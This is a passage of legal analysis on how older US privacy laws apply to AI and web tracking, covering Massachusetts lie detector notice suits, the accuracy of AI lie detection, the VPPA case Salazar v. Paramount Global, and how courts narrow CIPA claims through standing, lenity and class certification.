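Massachusetts has required the notice on job applications since 1986. Jones Day's *Increase in Class Actions Alleging Violations of Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute* says nobody tried to enforce the requirement for nearly 40 years. In April 2023, one law firm sued CVS and the retailer TJX on behalf of two applicants. The plaintiff dropped the TJX case within weeks. After CVS settled, the same firm filed two more suits over the notice in state court.

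Fisher Phillips' *Massachusetts Employers Facing a Wave of Lie Detector Litigation* (2025) blames the CVS settlement for the many suits that followed, most of them against retailers. According to Morgan Lewis, by May 2025 one New York firm had filed more than 20 in a year, often for the same people against different employers. Most of these suits did not allege that the employer had used a lie detector or AI. Both accounts come from law firms that represent employers, but the pattern is consistent with lawyers looking for job applications that lacked the required lie detector notice.

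The potential damages explain the interest in these claims. Applicants have three years to sue, and the statutory minimum is $500 per violation. An employer that received 10,000 applications in that time could owe $5 million if the defective form in each one counted as a violation. Littler, another firm that represents employers, noted that courts had not yet defined "each such violation" or "aggrieved".

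Judge Christopher Barry-Smith of a Massachusetts state court considered the meaning of "aggrieved" on 25 November 2025 in *Ababio v. Nike Retail Services*. *Job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation* (New England Biz Law Update, 2025) reported that he dismissed proposed class actions against Nike, Bloomingdales, Warby Parker and Walmart. Like Saris, he rejected the companies' argument that the statute lets people sue only over tests, because the notice requirement is part of the subsection that people can sue under. Another judge of the same court had accepted that argument in 2016.

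The plaintiffs lost anyway. Barry-Smith looked at how courts had read "person aggrieved" in other Massachusetts laws and required a "nonspeculative harm that is more than minimal or slightly appreciable". None of the four companies used lie detectors, so a warning about them would have changed nothing for the applicants. The $500 minimum did not remove the need for harm. The Illinois Supreme Court had read "aggrieved" more broadly in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), holding that a BIPA violation is enough, without further injury.

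In *Judge: job applicants can’t sue over lie detector violation*, Pat Murphy (2025) quoted two employment lawyers who criticised the Nike decision. Kevin Merritt asked whether it makes the notice requirement redundant, since an applicant now seems to need a lie detector test as well as a missing notice to sue. Joshua Robbins expected some employers to feel free to leave the notice out. Their concern is reasonable, though the statute also carries criminal penalties. The notice exists for people who do not know their rights, and they are the least likely to be able to prove that they would have acted differently if they had seen it.

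Federal judges have reached a similar position by applying the rules on standing. Saris remarked in a footnote that applicants who never took the HireVue interview "may well be in a different boat". Judge Murphy held that Saint Cyr had no standing to sue over the notice once his lie detector claim had failed, and sent that part of the case to state court, where the federal standing rule does not apply. Saint Cyr could face Barry-Smith's reading of "aggrieved" there, although it does not bind other trial judges. An applicant who took an AI interview can answer both objections better than one who only filled in a form because, like Baker, she can say that the notice might have stopped her from taking it.

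### Does software detect lies any better than a polygraph?

Doubts about accuracy helped persuade Congress to restrict polygraphs at work. The National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), showed why even a fairly accurate test is a poor way to screen people. If ten of 10,000 employees are spies, a test tuned to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. Dishonest applicants are more common than spies, but the same problem arises whenever most of the people tested are telling the truth.

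Detecting lies with face-reading software requires two uncertain inferences. The first is from facial movements to emotions, which Affectiva's system makes. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence for this step and found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are not. An employer would then have to infer dishonesty from the emotion, although honest people are often nervous in interviews. The polygraph has the same weakness because it measures arousal rather than lying.

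Words may be a better source of evidence than faces. Loconte and colleagues, in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023), trained a language model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It did well on the kinds of statement it had trained on, but little better than chance on a new kind. That is a serious limitation for hiring, because interview questions vary with the job. In 2025 Markowitz and Levine tested whether AI models could tell if people were lying. In one set of interrogation-style interviews, the models caught about 86% of the lies but recognised only about 20% of the truthful answers. An employer that rejected everyone such a model judged to be lying would turn away most of its honest applicants.

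An AI system could be better than human interviewers at spotting lies and still often be wrong. Bond and DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), combined some 200 studies and found that people judging without special aids were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well beat that in laboratory tests, where researchers know who lied. But employers seldom learn which applicants lied, so neither they nor their vendors can easily check whether a score is right.

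The evidence is somewhat better for predicting conduct than for catching lies. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of integrity tests, questionnaires that employers use to predict theft and other misconduct. The scores were only weakly related to job performance but more closely related to misconduct, particularly when workers reported it themselves. Software that scored interview answers for integrity might predict misconduct similarly well. That would not make it lawful in Massachusetts, because section 19B covers any test that purports to assess honesty, whether or not it works.

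## How far does a law on video rental records reach?

Congress passed the VPPA in 1988, a year after a video store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that Robert Bork's household had rented. Hardly anybody sued under it for two decades. Now lawyers file hundreds of class actions a year, according to the *Brief for Respondent* (2026) that Paramount filed while defending one of them. Many of the suits accuse a business of telling Meta which videos a visitor watched on its website.

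The VPPA is less useful against AI systems than CIPA or BIPA, because it bans only the disclosure of what someone watched. But companies use viewing records to build profiles of people and to train the systems that recommend videos, and some of those records pass from one company to another. The Supreme Court is considering how literally to read one of the law's definitions in *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, which it heard on 14 October 2026 and does not appear to have decided by early December. *Opinions of the Court* (2026) lists only two opinions from the current term, neither in that case.

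### Who and what the law covers

A "video tape service provider" is liable if it "knowingly discloses" "personally identifiable information" about a "consumer" without that person's consent. A plaintiff must satisfy each of those terms.

A provider is a business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal judge in California held that those words covered Hulu's streaming service, and MediaPost's *SCOTUS To Rule On Reagan-Era Video Privacy Law* reports that judges across the country have agreed that the law covers online video. That reading is easy to defend because the word "similar" allows for later formats. It is less clear whether a furniture maker with a few clips on its website is "engaged in the business" of delivering video. The word "prerecorded" gives live broadcasters a defence, and it could also matter for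 AI, because a program that generates a clip from a user's prompt is not delivering anything that existed beforehand. A generated clip already posted for others to watch is closer to a videotape.

A consumer is a "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from a provider. Both sides in *Salazar* accept that someone who watches free videos without buying or signing up for anything is not a consumer. They disagree about whether the goods or services must be video.

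The provider must also know what it is disclosing. Hulu won a case in 2015 over Facebook's "Like" button because the plaintiffs had no evidence that Hulu knew Facebook could link a user's identity to the title of a video. This defence is harder to use today because Meta openly offers its tracking code as a way to match website visitors with Facebook accounts.

### Does a Facebook ID identify a viewer?

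Most of the recent cases involve the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that also features in the suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT. On a page with a video, it sends Meta the page's address, which often contains the video's title, along with the Facebook ID of any visitor who is logged in to Facebook. More than half of S&P 500 companies use the pixel, according to a 2024 study cited in Balls and Strikes' *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026).

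The VPPA defines personally identifiable information to include anything that "identifies a person as having requested or obtained specific video materials or services". The clerk's list was plainly about Bork, but the pixel sends a number, and appeals courts disagree about who must be able to work out whose number it is for the definition to apply.

In *Yershov v. Gannett* (2016), a case about *USA Today*'s phone app, the First Circuit held that the VPPA covers information if the provider could reasonably foresee that the recipient would use it to identify the viewer. The Third and Ninth Circuits instead ask whether an ordinary person could use the information to identify the viewer. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, adopted their test in *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025). Detrina Solomon subscribed to a streaming service called FITE and alleged that its pixel had sent Facebook her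 ID and the titles of videos she watched. Her complaint reproduced the code, in which the title sat among strings of symbols and the ID followed the label "c_user". The court held that an ordinary person would not understand from this code what Solomon had watched, and upheld the dismissal. The next month, another panel of the same court wrote that *Solomon* had effectively ruled out VPPA claims over the pixel.

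The ordinary person standard lets a business know in advance what it may disclose, because its liability does not depend on what other data the recipient holds, which the business may be unable to find out. But the standard is a poor fit when a business sends Facebook's own ID numbers to Facebook. The law bans disclosure "to any person", and Facebook, the person that received Solomon's data, could identify her at once. Under the standard, a business can therefore give a full viewing history to the company best able to identify the viewer, as long as an ordinary person could not. In *Zellmer*, a BIPA case, the Ninth Circuit instead considered what Facebook itself could do with a face signature.

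The ordinary person standard does not always defeat pixel claims. The Ninth Circuit has suggested that an ordinary person might well identify someone from a Facebook link, and trial judges in California have let such claims proceed. As a result, a viewer in Los Angeles may have a case over the same code when a New York viewer's claim would fail.

### Salazar v. Paramount Global

In 2022, Michael Salazar signed up for a free email newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site that Paramount owns. He also watched clips on the site while logged in to Facebook, and he alleges that the pixel sent Facebook a record of them without his consent. He sued for himself and a proposed class of hundreds of thousands of people, seeking $2,500 for each.

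A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed the case in 2023 because Salazar had not subscribed to anything audiovisual. The Sixth Circuit agreed in April 2025, with one judge dissenting, and noted that Salazar had not alleged that the newsletter contained video, linked to video or led him to the clips he watched. According to the Supreme Court's *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), both courts assumed that Paramount was a provider and that the pixel had sent personally identifiable information. The question for the Supreme Court is only whether "goods or services" means everything a provider offers or just its audiovisual goods and services.

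Other appeals courts had already disagreed on this question. Salazar had brought a nearly identical suit against the National Basketball Association, and in 2024 the Second Circuit held that subscribing to the league's newsletter made him a consumer. The Seventh Circuit took the same view in 2025 in a case against the television network MeTV, reasoning that even buying clothing from a provider would make someone a consumer. The D.C. Circuit sided with the Sixth Circuit that August in a case over a newsletter from the publisher of the *Washington Examiner*.

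Salazar relies on the plain words of the definition, which says "goods or services" without the word "video". The definition of personally identifiable information does refer to "specific video materials or services", so the drafters evidently knew how to write "video" when they meant it. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports him and thinks the law protects anyone with "a commercial relationship" with a provider.

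Paramount replies that the words "from a video tape service provider" limit which goods and services count. Its lawyers point out that a customer of an internet service provider is someone who buys internet access from it. They also argue that the definitions mirror each other, since a consumer rents, buys or subscribes while a provider rents, sells or delivers, so both must describe the same transaction. Their best argument is that, on Salazar's reading, a person who watches a free clip on a restaurant chain's website is legally protected if she once bought a chicken sandwich from the chain, but not if she bought it from a competitor.

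That result is odd, but Paramount's reading does not entirely avoid it. Somebody who once paid 247Sports for a video would be a consumer, and could then claim protection when watching free clips, even though other visitors watch the same clips without protection. Paramount also relies on a 1988 Senate report explaining that a department store that sells videotapes must protect its records of those sales but not of other purchases. That passage concerns which records the law protects. Salazar agrees that the law does not protect a record of a sandwich purchase, and his claim covers only the videos.

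| Person who later watches free clips on the company's site | Salazar's reading | Paramount's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the company for streaming video | Consumer | Consumer |
| Signed up for its newsletter, which has no video | Consumer | Not a consumer |
| Bought a sandwich or a recliner from it | Consumer, if the company is a provider | Not a consumer |
| Bought a smart television from it | Consumer, if the company is a provider | Unclear |
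| Never bought or signed up for anything | Not a consumer | Not a consumer |

### The argument on 14 October

*Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear". She told Paramount's lawyer, Paul Clement, that companies could either get consent or stop selling people's private information. Getting consent, she said, was "Easy enough. People do it every day." Clement answered sarcastically that companies could also put everything behind a paywall.

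Kagan is right that a company can comply, though the VPPA requires more than most websites now do. Consent must be in a form separate from other legal terms, so a clause in a privacy policy of the kind OpenAI relies on would not be enough. Since 2013, customers have been able to consent online and in advance, for up to two years at a time. A company could ask for consent on one extra screen, but many visitors would presumably refuse. A paywall might replace the lost advertising money, but the law would still apply, because people who pay for video are consumers on either reading. Getting consent in future also does not help a company that faces claims over past conduct.

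Several of the other justices seemed less comfortable with Salazar's position. Justice Samuel Alito described the law as "based on the technology of the 1980s", Balls and Strikes reported, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh remarked that "Congress in the 1980s wasn't thinking about data sharing for targeted advertising". But the law's text allows for new formats with the phrase "similar audio visual materials", and although Congress may not have imagined the pixel, the 1988 law already covered marketing based on what people watch. It lets a provider share customers' names and addresses, along with the subject matter of what they watch, for "marketing goods and services directly to the consumer", provided that customers can opt out and the provider leaves out the titles.

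Kavanaugh and Justice Amy Coney Barrett also worried that almost any business with a video on its website could be sued. Business groups had raised the same concern. The docket, *No. 25-459* (2025), lists eleven outside briefs filed a week after Paramount's, from retailers, newspapers, film studios, Meta and others, and two filed a week after Salazar's. The Chamber of Commerce warned of "a sweeping and harmful transformation of the internet", according to MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce, Meta, Others Side With Paramount In Video Privacy Battle* (2026).

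Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasised the justices' doubts, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Court would probably side with Salazar but might limit the ruling. If Salazar wins, his case will go back to the lower courts, where Paramount can still dispute that a Facebook ID identifies him. Whoever wins, *Solomon* would continue to block most pixel claims in the Second Circuit.

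### Viewing records and AI

No court appears to have issued a leading ruling on an AI product under the VPPA. The closest dispute was over training data. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names, and offered $1 million for a recommendation system 10% more accurate than its own. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates could usually pick out that person's whole record. Subscribers sued under the VPPA in 2009. The following year Netflix cancelled a second contest and settled the suit, so no court decided whether the numbered records identified anyone.

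If such a case arose now, the outcome could well depend on which circuit's test for identification applied. The claim would probably fail under *Solomon*, because an ordinary person could not have matched the Netflix records to names. Under the First Circuit's test, a company that released similar data today would struggle to argue that the matching was unforeseeable. An AI developer that receives viewing histories under code numbers is in much the same position as Facebook, because it may be able to identify the viewers when an ordinary person could not.

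The VPPA does not stop a streaming service from training a recommendation system on its own records, because doing so discloses nothing. The law does require a provider to destroy records within a year after it no longer needs them for the purpose it collected them for. But the Seventh Circuit held in 2012 that customers cannot claim damages when a provider misses that deadline.

Sending the records to an outside AI company is riskier. The VPPA permits disclosures in the "ordinary course of business", the same phrase that helped RingCentral under the Federal Wiretap Act, but it defines the phrase to mean only debt collection, order fulfilment, request processing and the transfer of ownership. The Seventh Circuit has read "request processing" to cover a contractor that answered calls from customers of the film rental company Redbox. An AI vendor that answers subscribers' questions could probably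 qualify too. A vendor that used the same records to train models for other clients would be much less likely to qualify.

A video provider may take less legal risk by sharing a profile of a subscriber than by sharing the viewing records behind it. Software might infer from her history that she is pregnant or depressed, which could reveal far more than a film title, yet a provider that shared only that inference might not disclose any "specific video materials". Lawmakers in 1988 treated the list of titles as the sensitive part, but AI makes what a company can infer from the list at least as important.

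Smart televisions produce the most detailed viewing records. Many use automatic content recognition, which samples what is on the screen and matches it against a library of known programmes, whether the viewer is streaming, watching cable or playing a disc. Buyers of Vizio televisions sued under the VPPA over the sale of such data. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claim in 2017, and Vizio later settled for $17 million. *Salazar* could make these cases harder to bring. A television shows videos but is not a videotape or anything much like one, so under Paramount's reading a court could hold that buying a television does not make a person a consumer. Subscribers to Netflix or Hulu would be protected under either reading.

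### What the ruling could do to other old definitions

The Supreme Court has never interpreted the VPPA, as Smith Anderson's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Major Privacy Case* notes, and lawyers will quote whatever it says about applying a 1988 definition to the modern internet. The effect on state laws such as CIPA and BIPA would be indirect, because state courts have the final say on what those laws mean. The ruling would most directly affect cases under the Federal Wiretap Act and the federal polygraph law.

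If Salazar won, judges would be expected to apply broad words as Congress wrote them, even to technology and business practices that nobody had in mind. That would help plaintiffs when the broad words are in a ban, but defendants when they are in an exception. Megan Lisota lost her case against RingCentral partly because Congress exempted whatever a communication provider does in the ordinary course of "its business", and she needed the judge to read those words more narrowly than they look.

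If Paramount wins on the argument that "goods or services" means only what a provider supplies as a video provider, later plaintiffs with claims like Lisota's could use the same reasoning. They could say that a telephone company's exemption covers only what it does as a telephone company, not training AI for other products. Defendants could use the ruling to argue that old bans reach only the kind of conduct that prompted them. That argument would be stronger for the polygraph law, which lists particular machines, than for a wiretapping law that Congress rewrote in 1986 to cover the transfer of data "of any nature".

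The Court could also accept Salazar's reading of "consumer" while suggesting that a company with a few incidental clips is not "engaged in the business" of delivering video. That would address Kavanaugh's worry about every business with a website, while the law would still fully apply to companies whose main product is video. Courts applying other old laws could then read each definition as written and use the remaining terms to limit the law's reach, much as the Ninth Circuit did when it held that BIPA protects strangers as well as customers but covers only scans that can identify them.

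## How do courts narrow a law that seems to cover too much?

California legislators wrote CIPA with telephones in mind, made violations a crime and let each victim claim $5,000. Judges who read the law broadly can expose ordinary businesses to enormous claims, but a narrow reading can leave real eavesdropping unpunished. Most rulings limiting CIPA and similar laws concern tracking code on websites, but judges can apply the same reasoning to AI systems that listen to calls or read chats.

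### Did anyone suffer an injury?

Microsoft's software recorded Ashley Popa's clicks, her mouse movements and part of the mailing address she typed on a pet shop's website. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that she lacked standing because it found no concrete injury in the recording.

In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Rakoff (2025) relied on two Supreme Court decisions, *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which require a plaintiff to show a kind of harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, even if a statute gives her the right to sue. Rakoff looked for a comparable harm in the common law, the rules that judges developed case by case. He found "no free-roaming privacy right" there, only four separate torts: intruding on someone's seclusion, using her name or likeness, publicising her private life, and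 portraying her in a false light. Popa cited intrusion and publicity, which both require something "highly offensive" to a reasonable person. Rakoff's examples included a neighbour who spends two weeks photographing a bedroom through a telescopic lens.

Popa replied that Pennsylvania's legislators had already decided that interception harms privacy, so every violation injures somebody. The Ninth Circuit had said something similar in 2023, in a case about cars that copied drivers' text messages. Rakoff answered that in *TransUnion* the Supreme Court had let only some members of a class sue, although TransUnion had allegedly broken the same statute in every member's case. He thought the 2023 decision rested on what the cars had copied. Popa's lawyers later argued that legislatures may ban eavesdropping with technology "regardless of the topic of the conversation", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft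 Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*.

The common law offers more support to people who sue over telephone calls. The Restatement of Torts, the legal treatise that supplied the telescope example, also lists tapping telephone wires as an example of intrusion. Rakoff's comparison of the software to a shop clerk is also a poor fit for a recorded caller. Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *Ninth Circuit Dismisses "Session Replay" Lawsuit* that a clerk is unlikely to record what a shopper says to other people in the shop.

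Trial judges must now decide which information is private enough to give a plaintiff standing, and their answers are hard to predict. Judge Vince Chhabria found standing for a woman after Meta received data about her visits to an eating disorder clinic's website, and remarked that a person shopping for a football jersey might have none. In April 2026 another federal judge in California found no standing for visitors to food banks' websites, some of whom alleged that Meta's code had collected details of their disability and financial hardship, according to Inside Class Actions. The two results are hard to reconcile, since needing free food seems about as private as needing treatment.

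A company's promises can also affect whether a court finds that users were injured. Universal Music's websites let visitors click "Decline All" to refuse tracking cookies, but allegedly tracked them anyway. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group's Cookie Consent Didn't Harmonize* (2025) explains that the judge distinguished *Popa* because the pet shop had never said that it would not track anyone. An AI company that trains on customers' conversations after promising not to may therefore find it harder to deny that those customers were injured.

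The standing rule binds only federal courts. Plaintiffs were already suing under CIPA in California's courts, and *Popa* gave them another reason to do so. *CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits*, by Spencer Fane, a firm that defends companies, reports that the most frequent plaintiff, Vivek Shah, sends businesses a draft complaint addressed to the Los Angeles Superior Court. If a company moves such a case to federal court and then shows that the plaintiff has no standing, the federal court will usually send the case back to state court.

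Companies are now asking state judges for a similar limit. ZwillGen's *Appeals Court Cases May Finally Provide CIPA Section 638.51 Guidance* (2026) describes an appeal by Reuters, which argues that a visitor has no privacy interest in his device's IP address and so lacks the right to sue under CIPA. In *Drummer v. CoStar*, the Ninth Circuit is considering whether sharing IP addresses and similar data is an injury. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

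### Reading a criminal law strictly

Under the rule of lenity, judges read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the defendant, because nobody should go to prison under a law whose meaning they could not have known. The rule can also apply in a civil suit, since the same wording determines both whether a company owes $5,000 and whether it committed a crime.

The woman in Chhabria's case, Jane Doe, received a diagnosis of anorexia in 2021. In June 2022 she visited the website of Eating Recovery Center, which described communications with it as "100% confidential". The site used the Meta Pixel, and she began to see the clinic's advertisements on Facebook that day. The Northern District of California's *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025) records that Chhabria granted summary judgment to the clinic on her CIPA claim. He accepted that Meta had obtained the contents of her communications,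 because the addresses of the pages she visited showed that she was researching anorexia and its treatment. The remaining issue was whether Meta had read those contents, or tried to, while they were "in transit". He decided that it had not, in three steps:

1. Reading requires some effort to understand the meaning. Meta had run an automatic filter to remove data it did not want to store, which Chhabria thought was more like sorting mail than reading it.
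2. Transit ends when a message reaches its intended recipient. Each of Doe's actions reached the clinic about 0.2 seconds before the data went to Meta, and Meta had to reassemble the encrypted data before it could filter them.
3. Doe argued that section 631 also bans attempts to learn the contents, so capturing a message in order to study it later should be enough. Chhabria found this plausible but rejected it, partly because section 632 already covers secret recording and partly because of lenity.

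Chhabria reached this result "without a great deal of confidence", and acknowledged that it was strange for liability to depend on whether Meta got its copy a second before or after the clinic did. His argument about section 632 is also open to challenge. Section 632 binds people who secretly record their own conversations, and section 631 does not, so section 632 would still have had a purpose under Doe's reading.

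His first step would help people who sue AI vendors, because software that transcribes a call, labels the caller's mood and suggests a reply plainly makes an effort to understand the call. His second step could help some vendors. Granola takes the other speakers' voices from its user's computer after they arrive there, so it could argue that transit was already over. ConverseNow has less room for that argument because its software answered the calls itself. A judge could also treat a live conversation as one communication that continues until the speakers stop talking, which would defeat Granola's argument too.

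Not all judges have followed Chhabria. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let a customer's wiretapping claim against a chain of hair removal clinics go ahead, finding it plausible that Google had read her communications in transit, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*. That judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, without the evidence Chhabria had about how the technology worked, so the same defence might still succeed later in the case.

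Judge Jay Bybee of the Ninth Circuit proposed a simpler limit in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the suit over website chat that the shoe company won in July 2025. The court found too little evidence that Converse's supplier had intercepted the plaintiff's messages. In a separate opinion, Bybee wrote that section 631's ban on tapping does not apply to the internet because it mentions only "telegraph or telephone" lines and equipment. He thought any extension should come from California's legislature or appeals courts.

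Other judges do not have to follow a concurring opinion, and Bybee's point does not obviously affect the ban on reading messages, which covers any "message, report, or communication". If judges adopted his point, a customer who ordered a pizza by speaking to an AI agent on the phone could sue over a tap, but one who typed the same order into a chatbot on the same phone could not.

The highest court in Massachusetts used lenity to limit a different wiretapping law in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024). Kathleen Vita had looked up doctors and medical conditions on two hospitals' websites, which allegedly sent her browsing data to Google and Meta. The state's 1968 law bans secretly intercepting wire communications. The majority could not tell from the law's text or history whether browsing a public website counts as a "communication", since legislators had been concerned with conversations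 and messages between people. The majority therefore ruled for the hospitals and left the legislature to decide whether to cover web browsing expressly. The one dissenting justice thought the law's broad wording already covered it.

*Vita* leaves most claims about AI notetakers and call software intact, because those systems listen to people talking to each other. The majority also distinguished browsing from a patient's messages to a doctor or nurse. A conversation with ChatGPT is harder to classify because the user writes messages and gets answers, as she would with a person, but nobody at the other end reads her messages.

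### The instruction to favour privacy

The main argument against reading CIPA narrowly comes from *Flanagan v. Flanagan*, the California Supreme Court's 2002 decision on confidential telephone calls. Lower courts had disagreed about whether a call is confidential whenever a party expects that nobody is listening in or recording, or only when that party also expects the other person not to repeat what was said. The Supreme Court chose the first definition, which covers more calls, to fulfil CIPA's purpose by "giving greater protection to privacy interests". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted those words in its 2026 analysis.

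In *Flanagan*, the court chose the broader definition even though section 632 is a criminal law. That choice is compatible with lenity if lenity is only a tie-breaker. California courts generally use it that way, when two readings remain about equally reasonable after they have considered everything else. That includes the law's purpose, so a judge who follows *Flanagan* should seldom find a tie. Chhabria, who did not discuss *Flanagan*, took nearly the opposite position, that courts should generally choose the narrower reading of CIPA's ambiguities until the legislature rewrites the law.

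A defender of Chhabria could argue that *Flanagan* concerned an ordinary telephone call, the kind of communication the 1967 legislature had in mind, and did not require judges to apply the law to every new practice. That argument is fair for website analytics but weak for an AI system on a telephone line, because the call is still an ordinary telephone conversation and only the listener has changed.

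Broad wording also saves legislators from amending a law for each new device, but it may leave businesses unsure what the law forbids. Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) reported on a tentative ruling that a California appeals court gave in August 2026 in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*. A tentative ruling is a draft that judges share with the lawyers before argument. The case concerns whether CIPA's pen register section covers tracking software on *Variety* magazine's website, and the judges considered both the need for flexible laws and the need for businesses to know what is forbidden.

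The judges rejected the argument that a pen register must be a telephone device. California had copied its definition from a federal law that already covered the internet, and decades of federal rulings on the same words had given businesses fair notice, so the rule of lenity did not apply. But the plaintiff's claim still failed because a pen register records where a communication is going, and he had complained mainly that the software recorded his IP address, which shows where a communication came from. The judges would let him rewrite the claim.

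In May, a trial judge had read the law much more narrowly, holding that the pen register section does not reach software on commercial websites, according to the law firm Finnegan. The appeals court's approach is better because the judges found the limit in the definition and its history, without assuming that a 2015 law leaves out the internet. No final opinion appears to have followed by early December.

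Chhabria also thought it telling that the legislature had never updated section 631 for the digital age. That inference is weaker now because, when legislators ended private pen register suits over websites in 2026, they considered a much wider exemption but left section 631 unchanged. The committee's staff acknowledged that judges find the section hard to apply online but called it "a key protection".

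### When people's circumstances differ too much for a class

A judge who reads a statute broadly can still refuse to certify a class, usually because the members' circumstances differ too much.

Magnite, an online advertising company, uses a cookie that labels each browser with a string of characters. In July 2026 a federal judge in California refused to certify a class of Californians who had the cookie on their devices. Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen (2026), in *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification*, explain that the judge found that the members shared the question of whether the cookie was a pen register, but that several other questions differed among them. Magnite did not know whose browser each string labeled, so nobody could easily list the class members. They had visited many websites with different privacy policies and cookie banners, and whether each had consented depended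 on what that person had seen and understood. Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs had no common way to show that each person suffered the kind of injury *Popa* requires.

Baker Donelson's *CIPA Class Certification Denied*, also by lawyers who defend companies, describes as a paradox that the anonymity plaintiffs complain about in such cases prevents them from being certified as a class. But a company that really cannot identify people has probably done them less harm than one that can.

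Consent can be disputed even when a company knows its customers. In a suit against the bank Capital One, the judge held that consent depended on each customer's own understanding of the agreements, according to Fenwick's *California Federal Court Denies Class Certification CIPA Pixel Tracking Case*. But in the food bank case, the judge held on a motion to dismiss that the plaintiffs had consented by accepting Meta's policies. If accepting a policy counts as consent regardless of what the user understood, the answer is the same for everyone who accepted it, which suits a class action. If consent depends on each user's understanding, a judge can rarely decide it before seeing evidence. A company should not be able to argue for the first rule at the start of a case and the second at class certification.

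Plaintiffs can also lose if they cannot prove that their own communications were intercepted. The shoe retailer Rack Room Shoes lost its motions to dismiss in 2025. Kiefer and colleagues report that in September 2026 the same court refused to certify a class and then dismissed the claims for lack of standing, because the plaintiffs had no reliable evidence that Meta had intercepted their own communications. The fact that the website had used Meta's code when they visited was not enough.

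In July 2026, a California appeals court reversed a trial judge's refusal to certify classes of Adventist Health patients. The patients alleged that the hospital group had put tracking tools from Google and Meta on a password-protected patient portal and on a health questionnaire. Adventist's records showed who had logged in or filled in the questionnaire, and the patients offered evidence that the tools sent the same basic information each time. One set of evidence could therefore show whether the tools violated CIPA, though the court did not decide whether they had. State courts also do not apply the federal standing rule, which removes one of the obstacles in *Magnite*.

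Class certification does not always help plaintiffs, because a company that wins afterward can hold the whole class to the result. In *Hazel et al v. Prudential Financial, Inc. et al*, a federal judge in the Northern District of California certified a class against the insurer Prudential, but later ruled that its supplier had not read anyone's communications in transit.

Claims over AI telephone agents resemble the Adventist case more than *Magnite*. A vendor like ConverseNow has recordings of callers giving their names and addresses, and callers to the same chain may all hear the same greeting. Claims over notetakers are harder because hosts differ in whether they warn participants. The plaintiffs suing Otter could reduce that problem by focusing on training. A host who didn't know about the training could hardly have obtained consent to it, so the main question would be what Otter told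 people, which its records could show for everyone.

### When a system could do the forbidden thing but may not have

Judges have reached different results under three laws when a plaintiff shows only what a system can do. Many judges treat that as enough under section 631 of CIPA when deciding whether a vendor is an outsider. Judge Illston accepted it under BIPA in the case over Meta's voice recordings, but Judge Murphy rejected it under the Massachusetts lie detector law in Mozart Saint Cyr's suit against JPMorgan.

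| Law | Decisive words | What the system's ability can prove |
|---|---|---|
| CIPA, section 631 | "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn" the contents | That the vendor is an outsider, under the capability test |
| BIPA | "voiceprint", "scan of hand or face geometry" | That the data can identify a person and so fall under the act |
| Massachusetts lie detector law | "for the purpose of purporting to assist in" detecting deception | Little, without evidence of what the employer wanted |

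The results under BIPA and the Massachusetts lie detector law are easy to reconcile. BIPA regulates a kind of data, and whether data can identify someone depends on what a company could do with them, even if it never does so. The Massachusetts law regulates a test with a particular purpose, and an employer's ability to use an interview to look for lies does not show that it wanted to.

CIPA is the difficult one because section 631 regulates an act. The capability test settles only whether the vendor was an outsider. The plaintiff must still show that the vendor actually learned what people said, or tried to, so on this reading the test does not treat a possible wiretap as a real one. But the CIPA result is also the least secure of the three, because judges developed both the rule that the party exception can cover vendors and the test for when it does. A judge who followed Chhabria's advice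 to choose the narrower reading would prefer the extension test, while one who followed *Flanagan* would prefer the capability test.

Lenity also helps explain the wider pattern. The Massachusetts lie detector law carries criminal penalties, so lenity would support Judge Murphy's demand for proof of purpose. BIPA is purely civil, so lenity gives a judge no reason to read it narrowly.

Plaintiffs in federal court must also show standing, whatever the statute. Baker Donelson's *A Primer on Pixel Litigation* cites *Schallert v. Laird Superfood*, where the court dismissed a suit because the plaintiff described what a pixel could capture rather than what it did capture. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* lost for much the same reason.

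### Limits that fit the law and limits that only reduce the number of suits

Judges often worry openly that a broad reading would allow too many suits. Law360 reported that several Supreme Court justices raised the prospect of a flood of litigation when they heard *Salazar v. Paramount Global*. The concern is reasonable, but a limit that reduces the number of suits may not remove the right ones. One way to test a limit is to consider whether it would still make sense if only one person had ever sued.

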